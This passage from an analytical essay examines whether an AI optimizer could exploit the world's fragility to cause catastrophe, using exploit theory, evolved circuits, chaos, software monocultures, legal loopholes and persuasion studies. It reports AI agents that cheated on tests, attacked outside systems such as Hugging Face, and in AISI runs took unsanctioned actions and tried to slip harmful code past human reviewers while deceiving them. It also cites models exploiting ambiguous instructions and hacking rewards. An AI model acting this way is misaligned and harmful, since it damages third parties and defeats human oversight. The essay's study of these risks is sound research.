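This counts against the hope that good values in ordinary conversation will reliably carry over to hard tasks. By Pope's own test, most of these agents steered towards the thing that broke their rules. But several ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest, which is not how a simple score maximiser would behave. That fits Pope's view that rewards shape an agent's habits better than the view that an agent wants only the reward. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, so the incident can't settle which view is right.

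We also can't infer from these figures how likely an agent is to attack an outsider while doing ordinary work. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in, which shows how readily agents that were already cheating together took a further step. OpenAI must have launched at least 20,000 agents in all, and 700 is at most 3.5 percent of that total, but most of those agents never found the channel, and some had tasks they could solve.

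An impossible task almost automatically satisfies the premise of aim. An agent that cares a great deal about passing such a task has only illegitimate ways to do it, and some of these may involve other people's systems. Nick Hay made a similar point about AIXI and its reward channel. Most tasks are possible, but many are hard enough that cheating is the easier way to look successful.

### What the British tests add

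In a second case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people who reviewed it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

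| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left messages and materials that later agents found and reused. The absence of cases in the other five models is also modest evidence, because a model that misbehaved in 6.6 percent of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no case in 44 runs.

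AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence in pursuing the task. No one had told them to deceive anybody. The conditions also encouraged the behaviour, because AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses of the models, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But AISI does not think the faulty instructions fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

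AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. An agent's attack on a company reveals less about its values if it thinks the company is fictional than if it knows the victims exist. This makes little difference to the victims, though, and a system that often confuses real situations with fictional ones would be dangerous even with good intentions.

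Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", like the genie in stories who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places the AISI case in a growing string of disclosures, all involving models trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. These tests ask an agent to break into something and often switch off the safeguards, so they are where we should most expect an agent to break into the wrong thing. People are also watching these tests, so the cases can't show whether agents doing accounts or customer service behave the same way.

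The incidents support Yudkowsky's claim that an optimizer can attack without being an enemy. The agents had ordinary goals, and they harmed outside organisations because attacking their systems appeared to be a step toward those goals. Pope's concession also applies here. While the attack lasted, Hugging Face had to treat the agents like any other intruder, whatever their motives.

An agent that wants to know how a test is scored has a reason to break into a computer that might hold the answer, but no reason to cause a worldwide catastrophe, which would not help it. Such a break-in therefore supports a much weaker premise about the optimizer's aim than the forecast needs. The forecast requires a goal that a catastrophe would serve, or one that the optimizer would pursue so far that it caused a catastrophe as a side effect. A goal that more resources always help to achieve might be of this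 kind. Passing a test is not, as long as the agent stops when it has passed.

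## Whether a world without a specification can be exploited

Even if a worldwide catastrophe would serve an optimizer's goal, the optimizer still needs a way to cause one. The best evidence that a search can find such ways comes from ciphers, computer programs, image classifiers and Go programs, which people built for a definite job. Nobody built the world for a definite job, so it has no specification that an attacker could violate. Many critics consider this the weakest point of the argument from fragility. They doubt that the world resembles such systems (the premise of transfer) and that the damage would add up to a worldwide catastrophe (the premise of scale). To judge these doubts, we need to know what an exploit is and which features of software make exploits work.

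### How an exploit programs its target

Security researchers often describe an exploit as a program for a computer that nobody meant to build. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term "weird machine" first described how an attacker finds a kind of machine inside the target and programs it with carefully chosen inputs. The security researcher Thomas Dullien gave the idea an exact definition in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

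He begins with the machine the programmer has in mind, which has a set of permitted states and rules for moving between them when an input arrives. The programmer writes software that makes an ordinary computer behave like this machine. Apart from brief intermediate steps, any state of the computer that corresponds to nothing in her design is a "weird state". A programming mistake can put the computer into one, and so can a hardware fault that flips a bit.

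When this happens, the program keeps applying its rules to data that they don't fit. The attacker's inputs then act as instructions, and the program's own code determines what each one does. Dullien calls the resulting computer a weird machine. An exploit is a program for it that violates a security property, which is a rule that always holds for the intended machine.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with its own password. Anyone who sends a password receives the matching secret, and the server then deletes both. The server is secure if nobody can get a secret more easily than by guessing among about 4.3 billion possible passwords. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and assumed a very powerful attacker, who can stop the program once, at any moment, and flip almost any single bit in its memory.

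One version links its records in a chain. Each record fills three neighbouring cells with a password, its secret and the address of the next record, in that order. The attacker first stores and retrieves a few records of his own until one of them lies directly before the victim's. He then flips one bit in the address that leads to his record, so that it points one cell too high. The program now reads his secret as the password, the address after it as the secret, and the victim's password as the next address.

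So when the attacker sends his own secret as a password, the program accepts it. It then marks the three cells as free, which overwrites the third one, the victim's password, with the address of some free space. In Dullien's example that address is 12, so the attacker sends 12 as a password and the server gives him the victim's secret.

The other version keeps its records in a plain table and searches it from top to bottom. Here the flipped bit hardly helps the attacker, because the table contains no addresses to corrupt. Dullien proves that anything the attacker could achieve with the flip, he could also achieve without it by sending at most 10,000 more messages, which is very few compared with the 4.3 billion possible passwords. A user could not tell the two servers apart, but only the first is exploitable.

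Dullien thinks that programs are usually exploitable if the attacker has enough time to prepare, and that complexity helps the attacker. He also notes that experts often misjudge whether a flaw can be exploited. In several famous cases, including flaws in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server, much of the profession was convinced that attackers could do nothing useful with the flaw until someone exploited it.

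### Why exploits work so well on software

The attack on the linked server takes nine messages and one flipped bit. Every step works every time because software is discrete, so a memory cell can hold 12 or 13 but nothing in between. Real exploits can be long because their steps are so reliable. If each of the ten steps worked only nine times in ten, the whole attack would succeed about 35 percent of the time, and an attack with a hundred such steps would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts.

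Software is also repeatable. An attacker whose attempt fails can restart the program in exactly the same state and change one thing. He can do this on his own copy, where a failed attempt has no consequences for him and alerts nobody. Because every copy of a program is identical, an exploit that works on his copy will usually work on everyone else's. Dullien points out that an attacker who finds a way around a particular protection only has to find it once and can then use it repeatedly against the same target.

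Other targets have these features to a lesser degree. Power stations differ from one another, and an attacker cannot restore one to an earlier state to try again. A civil servant who has received one suspicious phone call will respond differently to the next, and attackers have no copy of a national government to practise on.

Computers have these features because engineers worked hard to provide them. The transistors in a chip are analogue devices, and no two are quite alike. A logic gate built from them drives its output quickly to high or low, so small differences don't matter and a program, or an exploit, runs the same way on millions of chips. This is a reason to expect targets outside computing to be harder to exploit, particularly many times over.

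### Finding causes that nobody listed

Dullien says we cannot define a flaw in software without considering what a flawless version would have been. If so, the world has no flaws in his sense, and the idea of a weird state does not apply to it, because the world has no intended version.

One reply is that people can say what they want to prevent without specifying the whole world. "Most people alive today will be alive next year" is a clear statement that an attacker could make false. It works like one of Dullien's security properties, even though the rest of the design is missing. A specification mainly helps a defender tell when something has gone wrong. An attacker needs a goal and some chain of causes that leads to it.

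The best evidence that a search can use causes nobody specified comes from electronics. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip whose connections software can change. The chip had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. An engineer would normally use a clock or timing components, but the chip had neither. Its 100 available cells responded within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the tones, and many people told Thompson that the approach could not work.

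The algorithm began with fifty random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It tested each one on the real chip for about five seconds, scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones, and bred the next fifty mostly from the better ones. None of the first fifty could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it perfectly.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held its cells at a constant value, one after another, and found that it needed only 32 of them. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. Engineers exclude such effects from their designs because they otherwise could not work out what a circuit would do. The algorithm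 selected circuits only by their score, so it could keep designs that relied on these effects.

In a later experiment, some evolved circuits relied on things outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own, from ten transistors. Oscillation was very unlikely to appear by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators. But some circuits scored well without oscillating, by amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with metal tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged.

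These experiments are good evidence that a search does not need a specification of its surroundings. Neither team had listed radio waves or stray electromagnetic effects among the available components, and the algorithms had no understanding of physics. But unlike an attacker on the world, the algorithms could rewire the whole target at will and received a score within seconds.

The circuits were also delicate. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when he heated the chip to 43 degrees Celsius or cooled it to 23.5. When he moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. An exploit that depends on fine physical details may therefore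 fail even on a target that looks the same.

After Thompson moved the circuit, a hundred more generations restored its perfect performance. At five seconds a test, that would take about seven hours, compared with two to three weeks for the whole original experiment. He also proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only sturdy designs would survive, though he wasn't certain this would work. An optimizer can probably make its methods less delicate in the same way, by trying them on many varied targets, but this takes more testing.

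### When tests are slow and people notice them

Thompson's algorithm ran about 250,000 tests. If each test had taken a day, as it might when testing how a company responds to an unusual request, the search would have taken about 684 years. An attacker could test a thousand companies at once and finish in 250 days, but each company would then receive an unusual request every day.

If each test has a one in a hundred chance of alerting someone who can stop the search, then by the 69th test it is more likely than not that somebody has noticed. Such an attacker has to succeed within dozens of tests. After 69 tests, Thompson's algorithm had barely begun its second generation, and none of the first fifty circuits could do anything useful.

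Noise also makes each test less informative. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a new approach works 55 percent of the time, when the old one works 50 percent of the time. She needs nearly 1,600 trials of each approach to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. On a program that behaves identically every time, she needs one trial to learn whether an input works.

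Thompson's experience shows how much a search depends on informative tests. Before he scored circuits by average voltage, he checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a digital 0 from a 1, and those experiments failed. The average voltage rewarded tiny improvements, like a lock that clicks for each correct digit, so the algorithm had something to build on.

The usual reply is that a capable optimizer would do most of its testing in a model of the target. One commenter on Jeffrey Heninger's AI Impacts essay, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, pointed out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, even if testing, manufacturing and approving it takes a year or more. His opponent replied that he would expect a virus capable of killing everyone to require a great many laboratory experiments, not just computation. Both points seem right. The two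 days of design relied on decades of earlier experiments, and nobody knew the vaccine worked until it had been tested.

Bird and Layzell argue that an algorithm searching inside a simulation cannot discover a new influence, because the simulation includes only the influences its programmer thought to include. When they simulated their circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real hardware, the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. Another simulated circuit did work once the simulation included the oscilloscope as a path for current, but by then the researchers knew about the oscilloscope's role.

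This weakens the argument from evolved hardware. The algorithms found unlisted causes because they tested their circuits on real equipment, and an attacker who does the same will have to run slow and visible tests. An attacker who works in a model avoids this, but is much less likely to find unlisted causes. She could still find unexpected combinations of known causes, as AlphaZero found new ways to play Go from the rules alone. How much of the world's fragility consists of such combinations is an open question, and it probably differs between chemistry, where the underlying laws are well known, and politics, where they aren't.

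Another reply is that an optimizer can work in small steps and correct mistakes as it goes. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working. If any failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds 12 percent of the time. If the optimizer can notice a failed step and try it once more, each step works 99 percent of the time and the plan succeeds 82 percent of the time.

That calculation assumes that failures are harmless. If half of them expose the plan and end it, the chance of success drops to about 32 percent. Small reversible steps help most where people don't notice failures or mistake them for ordinary accidents, as they probably do with many individual computer intrusions. This becomes less plausible as the steps get closer to a catastrophe, because people investigate large and strange events.

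### Prediction, and how much of it a plan needs

Some critics think a plan against the whole world would fail for a more basic reason. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, dispute the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in nearly every field. They use chaos theory to argue that even a superintelligence with computing power and memory bounded only by the laws of physics would face limits, because tiny differences in a chaotic system grow so fast that nobody can predict its behaviour for long.

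In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) describes a frictionless ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres (L) from the others. Suppose we know the ball's sideways position only to within a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the angle at which the ball meets its surface is uncertain by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this to 2d/R. After the ball travels the 5 centimetres to the next disk, its position is uncertain by at least 2dL/R, which is five times d.

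So the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If we know the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is at least 5^12 times as large, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we no longer know whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Better instruments help little. Improving our measurements from a hundredth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, a factor of 100,000, would let us predict only about seven more bounces. No amount of thought can overcome this, because nobody has the missing information.

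The mathematics of chaos is sound, and it rules out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes an AI saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in his next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with someone building the factories that kill us all. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument ridiculous because something chaotic would interrupt the chain and make the rest unpredictable. It adds that many people's worries about AI don't depend on this story.

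Critics replied that the essay says little about how well someone can play. Skilled pinball players trap the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back, so it spends little time between the disks. Heninger says this too, and regards it as evidence that people improve their performance by avoiding chaos. One critic concluded instead that unpredictable motion doesn't limit players to low scores, because a good player plays in a way that keeps the unpredictability from mattering. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argued that a good planner would look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

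An agent can also often control what it can't predict. Nobody can forecast which way a broomstick balanced on a finger will lean in a minute, but it's quite easy to keep it upright by watching it and moving the finger. The same critic argued that speed, good prediction and force can substitute for one another, so a very fast controller can manage with crude predictions and gentle pushes. His example was the fusion reactor, where fast systems hold hot gas in place by constantly correcting it, though it would otherwise escape within milliseconds. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather. Nobody can predict it more than about ten days ahead, but people can partly influence it, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day.

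Control of this kind requires the controller to act on the system constantly. An optimizer that had to adjust the world's affairs daily would need extensive access and would give people many chances to notice. Chaos therefore favours slow, closely managed plans over a single clever action that sets off a long chain of events, but it does not prevent a takeover.

Chaos is a weaker obstacle to an optimizer that wants destruction than to one that wants a particular future. Losing the pinball takes none of the skill needed to keep it in play, and someone who only wants to destroy a forest doesn't need to predict the path of each flame. But most systems that an attacker might care about are not on the verge of failure, and people usually recover from failed harvests and bank collapses. An optimizer that wanted resources after the catastrophe would also need to keep its own power supply and computers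 working, which requires control over what happens.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much. If unpredictable systems prevented anyone from planning well, humans could not have built cities or eradicated smallpox. Limits on prediction could protect us from a superintelligence only if humans had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. Nobody has shown this, and anyone who expects science to keep progressing has to deny it. The essay is right about the burden of proof, but nobody has shown how much structure remains either, or that much of it would be useful for attacking people.

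The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a more modest version of the argument from prediction in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They say they have not proved their claims but think them more likely true than false. In AI Impacts' summary, intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, while for long-term goals the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb. An AI running a company might then have little advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers.

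Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher average cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer time horizons. AI Impacts replies that the data fit another explanation equally well. If leaders also need charisma, and few people have both, organisations will choose some who are charming and slightly less clever. It also notes that finding good rules of thumb is difficult and that intelligence helps. The Swedish data cover only humans, so they can't show how a mind outside the human range would do. AI Impacts concludes that the difference in skill may be smaller than people expect, but probably isn't close to zero. That seems a fair reading of the evidence on prediction as a whole.

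### Many entry points and several barriers

Critics argue that the world has no single point of failure, because a successful attack on one target would leave the rest standing. Defenders of the argument from fragility reply that a large world also gives an attacker many places to try. Simple arithmetic shows why both are right.

Suppose an organisation has 100 entry points, such as employees' computers, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting through each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

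Now suppose that an attacker must get past three barriers in succession to do serious damage, and has a 10 percent chance of passing each. If the barriers are independent, his chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Each barrier is ten times weaker than one of the entry points, but together they are much stronger because the attacker has to defeat all of them.

Most real systems combine many entry points with successive barriers. With 100 entry points at 1 percent each and three such barriers behind every one, an attacker has only about a 0.1 percent chance of getting all the way through somewhere. The forecast of catastrophe also depends on how many breaches a catastrophe requires. With 100 entry points and no further barriers, some breach is likely, but the chance of five or more is only about 0.3 percent. A large number of targets helps an attacker who needs one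 success, but not one who needs nearly all of them to fail.

These calculations depend heavily on protections failing independently, and it is easy to assume independence where it doesn't hold. At the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan, emergency diesel generators were supposed to supply power if the connection to the grid failed. In March 2011 an undersea earthquake cut the connection and caused a tsunami that flooded nearly all the generators, so two protections that looked separate failed from the same cause.

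A small chance of a shared cause of failure can undo most of the benefit of several barriers. Suppose again that each of three barriers fails 10 percent of the time, but that 1 percent of the time they all fail together because of a weakness they have in common. The chance that all three fail is then about 1.1 percent, eleven times what it was before. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 1.0 percent, whereas a fourth independent barrier in the original calculation would have cut the risk tenfold.

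Accidents involve shared causes of failure only by chance, but an attacker looks for them because finding one helps her more than finding weaknesses in single barriers. If she finds the cause that the three barriers share, her chance of passing all of them may rise from 1.1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

### The same software everywhere

Software is the clearest source of shared causes because so many organisations run identical copies of it. Security specialists call this a "monoculture", a term from farming. A flaw in a widely used program affects everyone who uses it, just as one disease may destroy the whole crop of a farmer who plants a single variety of potato.

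On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its protective software. Because that software runs deep in the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and television stations lost systems they relied on.

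The 8.5 million computers crashed together because they had all received the same file from the same company. If each had instead had an independent one in a thousand chance of crashing on a given day, about 8,500 would have crashed, rarely more than a few hundred away from that, and the chance of all of them crashing would have been negligible. The owners had installed the company's software to protect themselves from attackers, and many probably thought their systems were unconnected with one another's.

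The outage was an accident, so it shows only that such shared causes exist. An attacker who controlled the same update system could presumably have done much more damage, for example by erasing disks. But taking control of it is harder than finding a flaw in some neglected program, and CrowdStrike has strong reasons to guard it.

The damage was also limited. The 8.5 million devices were fewer than 1 percent of all Windows computers, and Apple and Linux machines, which did not receive the file, kept running. At some airports, staff wrote boarding passes on paper. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and although technicians had to repair many computers by hand, nearly all were working again within ten days.

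Those handwritten boarding passes illustrate an advantage of a world without a specification. A program in a weird state keeps following rules that no longer make sense, but people can often notice this and do something else, even if nobody planned for it. It is uncertain how far one can rely on this, because improvising takes time and requires people who still know how to work without the computer.

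Using a variety of software makes small failures more common and total failure much rarer, so whether it reduces the risk depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a country's ten power companies all run the same control program, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in it. She then has a 10 percent chance of being able to attack all ten. If each company instead runs a different program with the same 10 percent risk, and the flaws are independent, the chance that she can attack at least one rises to 65 percent, but the chance that she can attack all ten falls to one in ten billion.

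A forecast of worldwide catastrophe depends on total failure, so the critics' objection about single points of failure has force wherever the world's systems really do differ. But ten different control programs may contain the same encryption library, and ten companies may buy the same model of transformer. An AI system that could study all ten programs at once might also find a different flaw in each, and its own ability would then be the shared cause. Variety protects less as the attacker's chance of success against each program rises. In the calculation for ten different programs, raising that chance from 10 percent to 90 percent raises the chance of successfully attacking all ten from one in ten billion to about 35 percent.

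## Laws, markets and human judgement as targets

Some parts of the world have written rules. A tax code sets out how much each person owes, a stock exchange has rules for turning orders into trades, and a constitution sets out who may sit in parliament. Human judgement has no written rules, but people's choices are regular enough that a program can predict many of them. If the premise of transfer holds anywhere outside computing, it should hold for laws, markets and human judgement.

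### Hacking without a computer

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. The definition covers any system of rules, and his examples include racing teams that modify their cars in ways the rule-makers did not think to forbid. He treats the American tax code as a program that calculates the amount owed from a year's financial information.

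Like other programs, the tax code has bugs. In 2017 Congress passed a tax law that applied the rates for trusts and estates to children's unearned income above a small allowance. Congress overlooked that this income includes the benefits children receive when a parent in the military dies, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody can use it to pay less. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" is a vulnerability. A company assigns its patents and other intellectual property to subsidiaries in Ireland and the Netherlands, which shift the profits to places with little or no tax. This depends on how the tax laws of several countries interact, so someone who checked only one country's law could miss it.

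Thousands of tax lawyers and accountants already search for loopholes in tax law, so the existence of weaknesses is as well supported there as it is in software. Schneier thinks AI will change the speed, scale and scope of the search. Automated traders already act faster than any person can. A free online service has helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. As computers decide more loans, job applications and bail hearings, a trick that fools them affects more of people's lives.

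He worries most about hacks that nobody asked for. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and switch on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. An AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design, and its owners might never find out.

But Schneier expects some systems to be harder for AI to hack than others. To search for hacks, an AI needs rules that a computer can process and feedback on how well each attempt did. Financial markets come closest to providing both, so he expects them to be among the first targets. Most human systems are more ambiguous, and he calls this ambiguity a "near-term security defense".

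Elsewhere in the essay he says that systems governed by flexible norms are more vulnerable to hacking, because they leave more room for interpretation. Both claims can be true. A vague rule gives a clever lawyer more interpretations to exploit, but it also makes it hard to tell whether any of them will work. A program can quickly generate a huge number of readings of the word "reasonable", but a court may take years to rule on one of them.

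### Undoing the result

Ambiguity also gives people a chance to undo a hack. The same 2017 law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards, so someone thought of paying the 2018 taxes in 2017. Before the year ended, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled that most such payments would not count.

The theft from The DAO in 2016 shows what happens when a system's designers try to do without human judgement. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments in a currency called ether. It raised ether worth about $150 million, and its terms gave the program's code precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

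An investor who wanted to leave could move her share into a new fund. The program sent the money before it set her balance to zero, and a payment could trigger code that the recipient had written. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used this to repeat his request while the program was still handling the previous one. Someone with a balance of 100 who makes the request twenty times receives 2,000. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

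Someone claiming to be the attacker then published a letter arguing that he had merely used a feature of the code and that the ether was legally his. He had a case under the fund's own terms, because they made the code the specification and the code permitted the withdrawal.

The fund's rules also kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, and Ethereum's developers and users spent that time arguing about whether to intervene. On 20 July most of them adopted a new version of the network's software, which moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused because they thought a record lost its purpose if people could rewrite it when they disliked the outcome. They carried on with the old record, now a separate currency called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept what he had taken.

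So an appeal was possible even in a system designed to have none, because people ran the computers and could agree to run different software. They needed several weeks and lost part of their community. Established institutions reverse outcomes more routinely. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices, which recovered most of the loss within the hour. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had gone through at absurd prices.

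Institutions can also accept a hack. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, an article about Schneier's book *A Hacker's Mind*, mentions the dunk in basketball, which began as a hack and became part of the game.

These remedies protect money better than lives. A court can order a thief to return ether, but it can't reverse a death, so judges can do nothing useful about a loophole that quickly leads to irreversible harm. For most loopholes, though, an attacker who gets past the rule still has to get past the people angered by the exploit.

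### Whether language models find loopholes

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested language models on 36 known American schemes for reducing tax, most of them from the IRS's public list. Each scheme took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct. The researchers asked the models whether each scheme would achieve its goals, then changed one step so that the scheme failed and asked again.

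OpenAI's o3 model judged 35 of the 36 working schemes viable, but also 12 of the 36 broken ones. Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 35 working schemes and 20 broken ones. "Viable" here means that the scheme has a reasonable legal basis, which may spare the taxpayer a penalty even if the scheme would lose in court. When the researchers asked whether the broken schemes were legally correct, a stricter test, o3 and Claude 4 accepted none. But the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until neither model accepted any, so these zeros are weak evidence of the models' skill.

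If a model invented 1,000 tax schemes, of which ten would work, and judged them at o3's rates, it would approve nearly all of the ten and about a third of the rest, or 330. Only about 3 percent of the approved schemes would work, but a tax lawyer would have to read about 340 schemes instead of 1,000 to find them. None of the models consistently produced workable schemes of their own, although an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, came up with one that appears to work and to be new.

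*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the American tax code with only one of three prompting methods, and struggled without an expert's guidance.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, looked for legal flaws that could disrupt a government. They define a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw in the law that takes effect immediately without a court case, causes serious disruption and takes weeks or months to repair. Their main example is section 44 of Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members, including the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, were found to hold a second citizenship, often without knowing it. The resulting disruption lasted about 18 months.

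The case is less alarming than they suggest. They are wrong that the discovery forced Joyce to resign and paralysed normal government. He stayed in office until the High Court ruled that he had never been eligible, and he won his seat back at a by-election five weeks later. Parliament continued to pass laws throughout. The flaw was real and had gone largely unnoticed for over a century, but it took effect through a court, and voters could reverse the result.

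Sadler and Sherburn tested six AI models on real legislation in which they had lawyers plant flaws, for example by slightly narrowing a definition so that conduct the law should forbid became legal. Each model received the original and altered texts and had to explain the flaw. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 10 percent with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so its true ability may be close to zero. The others scored between about 2 and 7 percent.

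The test was easier than real life because the lawyers had cut the laws down to the relevant sections. But it was also harder, because only the planted flaw counted as a right answer, while a real legal system may contain many flaws. Sadler and Sherburn say the models did worse than one would expect of legal experts, but they give no scores for lawyers on the same puzzles. The models also date from the first half of 2025, so their low scores are poor evidence about the much stronger systems available now.

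Two other studies suggest that ambiguity will protect less as models improve. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. The stronger models noticed the ambiguity and exploited it to pursue their goal. For example, someone told to "send some of the files" might send one useless file and claim to have obeyed.

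*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that learned by trial and error in simulated systems of rules. Some simulations copied real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had since closed, and the models found such loopholes again. The training supplied the feedback that Schneier thought a search of human rules would lack. But other language models stood in for the institutions and judged what each action achieved, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human official would have accepted the result. The models may also have read about the old loopholes, which were public knowledge.

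### Steering choices in a game

If officials and judges can undo a hack, an attacker might try to influence them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to steer people's choices. The program needed too many attempts to train on people directly, which would have been slow and expensive. So they first trained a neural network to imitate how people behave in a simple game, and then trained the program against that network.

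In one game, players chose repeatedly between two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. Its aim was to make people prefer one particular square. The 157 people who played against it chose that square 70 percent of the time.

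The adversary did this mainly through timing. It rewarded the target square early, when the player was likely to choose it. Once the player had settled on that square, the adversary assigned rewards to the other one, where the player was unlikely to see them.

In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw one kind of shape and do nothing when they saw another, rarer kind. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

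In a third experiment, each player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot at first to win trust, and then much less. If a cautious player invested 4 units, which became 12, the adversary might return 9 in an early round, but it returned nothing in the last round. One trained to equalize earnings used the same techniques to produce a fair result.

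These experiments are fairly good evidence that attacks transfer, because the adversary trained only against a network that imitated people and still worked on real people. In the first game it got the network to choose the target 76 percent of the time, and did almost as well with people, at 70 percent. But it needed an accurate model. An adversary trained against a standard mathematical model of learning, instead of one based on human data, got the network to choose the target only 58 percent of the time.

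These experiments are weak evidence about more important decisions. The adversary controlled every reward the players saw, and the players had no outside information and nobody to consult. Each smiley face was worth one cent, so at most 50 cents depended on the choices in the first game. Dezfouli, who works at the Australian research agency CSIRO, calls the research "theoretical" in the agency's news release *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), though he thinks its implications could be staggering.

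### Out-arguing the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion in real conversation, with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

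The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | Further shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
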